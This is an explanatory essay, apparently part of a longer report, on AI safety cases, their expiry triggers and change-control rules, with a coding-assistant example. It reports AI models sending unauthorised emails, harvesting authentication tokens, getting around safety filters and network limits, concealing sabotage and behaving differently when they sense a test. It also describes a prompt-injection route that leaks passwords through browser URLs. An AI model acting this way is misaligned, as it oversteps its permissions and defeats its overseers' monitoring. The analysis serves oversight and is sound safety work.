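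Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported increases in the model's ability to conceal sabotage and in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", meaning it took steps nobody had asked for. Anthropic decided neither was serious enough to affect the release. The second problem had also appeared in real work. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model had sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. During internal pilot use, it had aggressively collected authentication tokens, the digital keys that let software act for a user.

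Anthropic said prompting could correct this behaviour, so the remedy was a written procedure. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" and counted the company's internal monitoring among the safeguards.

Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitors caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions during internal use and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic added that the model was trying to finish the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal".

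That isn't really an envelope argument, since the behaviour occurred in normal internal use. Anthropic argued that it was rare and had an innocent motive. The rate is useful, but an operator with a million outputs a day could still see almost 100 such attempts in that time. The motive is less reassuring, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face also seem to have been trying to do well on their assigned test.

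Excluding a failure because it happened only in a test is also hard to defend, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* report that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, and that some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common when researchers suppressed this awareness. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that its successor, Mythos Preview, showed internal signs of suspecting a test in about 29% of transcripts. A model may therefore behave better in a test than it would in use, or worse if the situation is so contrived that it treats the test as a game. Testers who see only the test can't easily tell which has happened.

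Monitoring real use can help catch behaviour that a review before deployment misses. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before using it more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out. A safety case that relies on monitoring also needs evidence that the monitoring works. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model three days after publishing it, to say that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system.

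### How Anthropic updates its assessments

Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Each new model also gets a system card, which explains whether the model changes the overall assessment in the latest report.

Events in the summer of 2026 tested this arrangement. In the Opus 5 card of 24 July, Anthropic rated alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions) as very low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that three weeks later Anthropic raised its broader estimate for high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had begun searching its records for those incidents on 23 July, the day before it published the card.

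The company deserves some credit for moving a published rating in the unwelcome direction. But the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also had to revise an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons because of the eleven-month gap in its filters. Several models came out during those months, so reviewing the assessment at each release was not enough to find the gap, which required checking that the filters still covered the traffic.

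### DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the few public safety cases for a leading AI model. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Proving that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good goals would have been very hard, so Phuong's team argued that it couldn't do severe harm even if it had bad ones.

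Let S be the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans, and let A be basic situational awareness, which means that the model knows enough about its own circumstances to make use of them. The argument is:

Severe harm requires both S and A.

The model lacks S, or it lacks A.

Therefore, the model can't cause severe harm.

The argument holds if both premises are true, and the second is fairly easy to meet because the model has to lack only one of the abilities. Phuong and colleagues tested for both abilities with a series of tasks. They based the need for stealth on experience with human employees. Ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so they expected a badly behaved AI under similar supervision to need similar skill.

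In an operational-envelope justification, S and A together would be the trigger condition. The envelope would be "internal deployment", meaning use inside the company.

### What the reviewers found

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case, roughly four person-months in total. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) called it an excellent example to work on. They praised its clear structure, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to publish those tests, and found it unusually open about some of the objections that could defeat it.

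Their most basic difficulty was working out what the safety case covered. The case does not define severe harm, so they chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could mean a few DeepMind teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search, Chrome and Android. Unless the case specifies which, nobody can check whether a particular use is inside the envelope.

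The case also doesn't describe the system it covers, so it is unclear whether the claim is about Gemini alone or about Gemini with its tools, memory and human supervisors. The reviewers' own description has eleven components, including the people who assign tasks, the scaffold, the access controls and the logs. DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model.

This gap matters because other components could supply part of what the model lacks. The model can gain situational awareness from stored notes and retrieved documents that show where it is and how its work is checked. A scaffold can combine steps that each look harmless, so the model needs less stealth of its own. A model that fails both tests might therefore still meet the trigger condition once it is connected to these components.

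The reviewers challenged the first premise with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

CrowdStrike is a good example, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were honest mistakes, so they refute DeepMind's broadest wording, that the model "could not cause severe harm", more clearly than its narrower claim about harm through scheming. A scheming model would at least have to hide its intentions until it had pushed the bad update through.

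For the second premise, the reviewers judged the tests moderate evidence that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. A model that doesn't show knowledge of its situation may lack that knowledge or may have chosen not to use it, and DeepMind's tests can't distinguish between the two.

### Four months of validity

The case has a stated but vague lifetime. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that this expectation was informal, had no measurable limit and included no mechanism for reopening the case.

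They also noticed that DeepMind had a commercial reason to build the capabilities that would invalidate its safety case. Situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, and so do several of the skills behind stealth, such as planning and understanding what other people believe. DeepMind's engineers were therefore working towards the point where the case would no longer hold, whereas Boeing had no wish to make its 787 counter overflow sooner.

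Outside review is hard to fit into such a short period. If reviewers had started on the day of publication and taken the same three months, DeepMind would have received their findings about a month before the validity period ended.

The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, but they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one. It may have been only a research exercise, in which case some of the missing documents would be less surprising. Phuong clarified the main claim before the review began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field. They had access only to what DeepMind had published, so the company may have a fuller description of the system.

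Any developer would struggle to meet some of their demands. They cite the one-in-a-billion failure probabilities that safety-critical industries often require, but that standard doesn't help a developer choose between two models that both fall far short of it.

### Deciding when a safety case expires

Critics of safety cases have argued that a developer could present one convincing case, after which "testing can stop". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls this a misunderstanding, because engineers in safety-critical industries keep evaluating a system after its release. It also concedes that writing on safety cases for AI alignment has left out this later evaluation, which may explain the misunderstanding.

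The DeepMind reviewers recommend that every safety case state the model version, deployment context and measured capabilities for which it is valid. They also recommend that it list re-evaluation triggers, which are events agreed in advance after which the owner must reopen the case. Their examples are a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment and new information about threats.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to an invented robot maker, RobotCorp, that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The safety claim is valid for three months and covers one combination of model, scaffold and permissions. If RobotCorp moves to a newer Gemini, the agent can no longer merge its code into the product until someone has revalidated the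 new combination.

This is a strong trigger because the permission lapses by default, without anyone having to decide to reopen the case, and people who want the new version have a reason to do the tests. However, it has only been tried on paper, and the team did not approve the agent. They decided instead to invest in better controls and gather more evidence.

RobotCorp couldn't simply reuse DeepMind's safety case, because it relies on supervision by DeepMind that customers don't get when they buy the model. RobotCorp also wanted to keep losses from bad code below $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold the reviewers had assumed for DeepMind. Barrett and colleagues suggest that AI developers borrow a practice from railway engineering, where a supplier lists the conditions a customer must maintain for the component's safety claim to hold. Lions recommended a similar practice after the Ariane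 501 failure.

Customers of a hosted model also can't assume that they are still using the configuration they assessed, because the provider may update the model without notice (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*).

Developers can also change the conditions that trigger a reassessment. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which companies state when they will test a model and what they will do with the results. One company wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting" how often it would update its work, but not whether the updates would become more or less frequent. Another revision replaced a promise of external and government access with a clause that left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and the company didn't mention the change in its announcement.

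Each kind of trigger misses something:

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Anthropic's risk reports, every three to six months | Changes between reports |
| A new configuration | RobotCorp's agent loses its merge rights | An update that the provider doesn't announce |
| A jump in capability | One framework in *Silent Revision* used a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of training effort adjusted for better methods | A new tool, which needs no training |
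| An incident | Anthropic's higher risk rating in August 2026 | Problems that haven't yet done visible harm |

For each monitored condition, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person with authority to act. A safety case probably needs all four. The survey also proposes targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation when a robot gains new physical authority or meets new hazards. People can still disagree about which changes are minor, and regulators in older industries have had to write rules for deciding this.

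### Four rules for changes

| Rule | Who decides | Test | What happens to earlier permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants: 10 CFR 50.59 | The plant's operator, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change meets any of eight criteria | Would it more than minimally raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or make a new type possible? | Exemptions keep their original terms, and the operator can't use this rule to widen one |
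| US chemical plants: management of change | The plant's owner | Is it anything other than a "replacement in kind"? | The owner reviews them; a temporary change needs a time limit |
| US medical devices: predetermined change control plan | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the plan, then the manufacturer makes the changes | Is the change in the plan, and does it pass the agreed tests? | The original authorisation covers planned changes only |
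| EU AI Act: substantial modification | Usually the provider, with an outside assessor for some systems | Was it unplanned, and does it affect compliance? Or does it alter the intended purpose? | The system needs a new conformity assessment |

The nuclear rule lets an operator make many changes without prior NRC approval, but the operator must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. Under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident is "minimal" if it is no more than 10% of the difference between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit.

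Small increases can still add up, because the operator measures each one from the latest figure. After n changes that each use the full allowance, the share of the original margin left is:

0.9^n

Ten such changes would leave about 35%. An AI operator who applied the same rule to weekly updates could be down to 0.4% after a year. (The guidance sets a lower ceiling for many accidents, so a nuclear operator would have to stop sooner.)

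The rule also depends on the operator recognising an important change. The San Onofre nuclear plant in California replaced its steam generators with a modified design, and the operator concluded that most of the design changes didn't need NRC approval. A tube leaked in January 2012, inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and the plant never restarted. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed opportunities to question the operator's evaluation.

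*Management of change* covers more but leaves the decision to the company. Under the US rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, the owner must record the technical basis for a change, its effect on safety, any new procedures, how long the change will last and who authorised it. Workers must get training before the changed process starts. The only exemption is for a replacement part that meets the original design specification.

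The 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England shows why chemical engineers treat even temporary changes this way. Staff removed a cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe, without properly calculating the forces on it. The pipe failed two months later and the explosion killed 28 people.

The FDA's approach, which Congress authorised in 2022, was designed for software that manufacturers expect to improve. A manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, the tests each change must pass and the likely effects on patients. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without further approval. When a later device is compared with this one for approval, the comparison uses the version from before the planned changes. This keeps the baseline fixed and prevents gradual drift.

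The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that the provider planned and documented in the initial assessment, which don't count as substantial modifications. These rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives owners some reason not to change old systems.

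### A coding assistant gets a browser

Suppose a company approves an AI assistant to read its source code and run tests on a machine without network access. The security team knows that the assistant sometimes obeys instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a comment in third-party code. They accept this because a misled assistant has no way to send the company's secrets to anyone. For the same reason, they waive a rule that programmers must remove passwords from the code before an AI reads it.

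Six months later, the programmers ask for a browser so that the assistant can look up documentation.

| Premise | Without network access | With a browser |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger:** secrets leak only if a misled assistant has a route out | Plausible | Still plausible, but strangers now write some of what it reads |
| **Boundary:** a route out lies outside the envelope | True by design | False, because browsing provides one |
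| **Containment:** the assistant stays cut off | A firewall blocks all traffic | The firewall has to let some traffic through |
| **Persistence:** none of this changes | True for six months | False from the day the browser is switched on |

Making the browser read-only wouldn't restore the boundary. To load a page, the assistant has to send the page's address, and a hidden instruction could make it request an address with a password in it. The website's owner would then find the password in the server's log.

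The earlier safety tests aren't enough evidence either, since models that refuse a request in chat sometimes carry it out when they have tools. The firewall also needs more scrutiny than before, because Anthropic's monitors detected Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around network restrictions.

The password waiver is easier to overlook because nobody is asking to change it, and the programmers who want the browser may never have heard of it. If the security team wrote "depends on no network access" in the waiver, a search for that phrase will find it. Otherwise the company may give the assistant internet access while it still has every password in the code.

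The browser makes a new type of accident possible, so a rule like the nuclear one would require the programmers to get approval from outside their own organisation. Few companies have a regulator for this, but a security team that doesn't report to the programmers' manager could give the approval instead.

Under management of change, the company could approve the browser after writing down why it is needed and how it affects the safety argument. Writing down the reason could lead to a better idea. The programmers only want documentation, so the company could copy it to an internal server. The assistant would still have no connection to the outside, and the old argument and the waiver could both remain valid once someone had checked the copied pages for hidden instructions.

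Under an FDA-style plan, the programmers can add the browser without applying again only if the security team included it as a planned change six months earlier. The team might have listed "documentation search on approved sites" and required 3,000 attempts to mislead the assistant without a leak. By the rule of three, passing would support a leak rate below one in 1,000 for attacks like those in the test. Attackers can invent new attacks after seeing which ones fail, so the plan should also limit what the assistant could leak.

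The EU rule probably wouldn't apply, because a coding assistant isn't normally a high-risk system. If this one were, adding an unplanned browser that weakened its cybersecurity would be a substantial modification, and the company would need a new assessment. A customer who added the browser to another firm's product would take over that firm's legal duties as the provider.

All four rules apply to the browser because it is an obvious change. A change is much harder to classify when a vendor replaces the model but keeps the product name. An engineer can check whether a new valve meets the old valve's specification, but nobody has a complete specification for how a language model behaves, so "replacement in kind" has no clear meaning. The nuclear test is also hard to apply, because the operator would have to estimate whether the chance of a failure had risen more than minimally, and detecting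 a two-point drop in one property can take thousands of questions.

The FDA's method looks the most practical for such updates. The company would choose the tests in advance and give a new version the assistant's permissions only after it passed them. The company would also need a contract that fixes the model version or requires notice of a change, so that it knows when to test.
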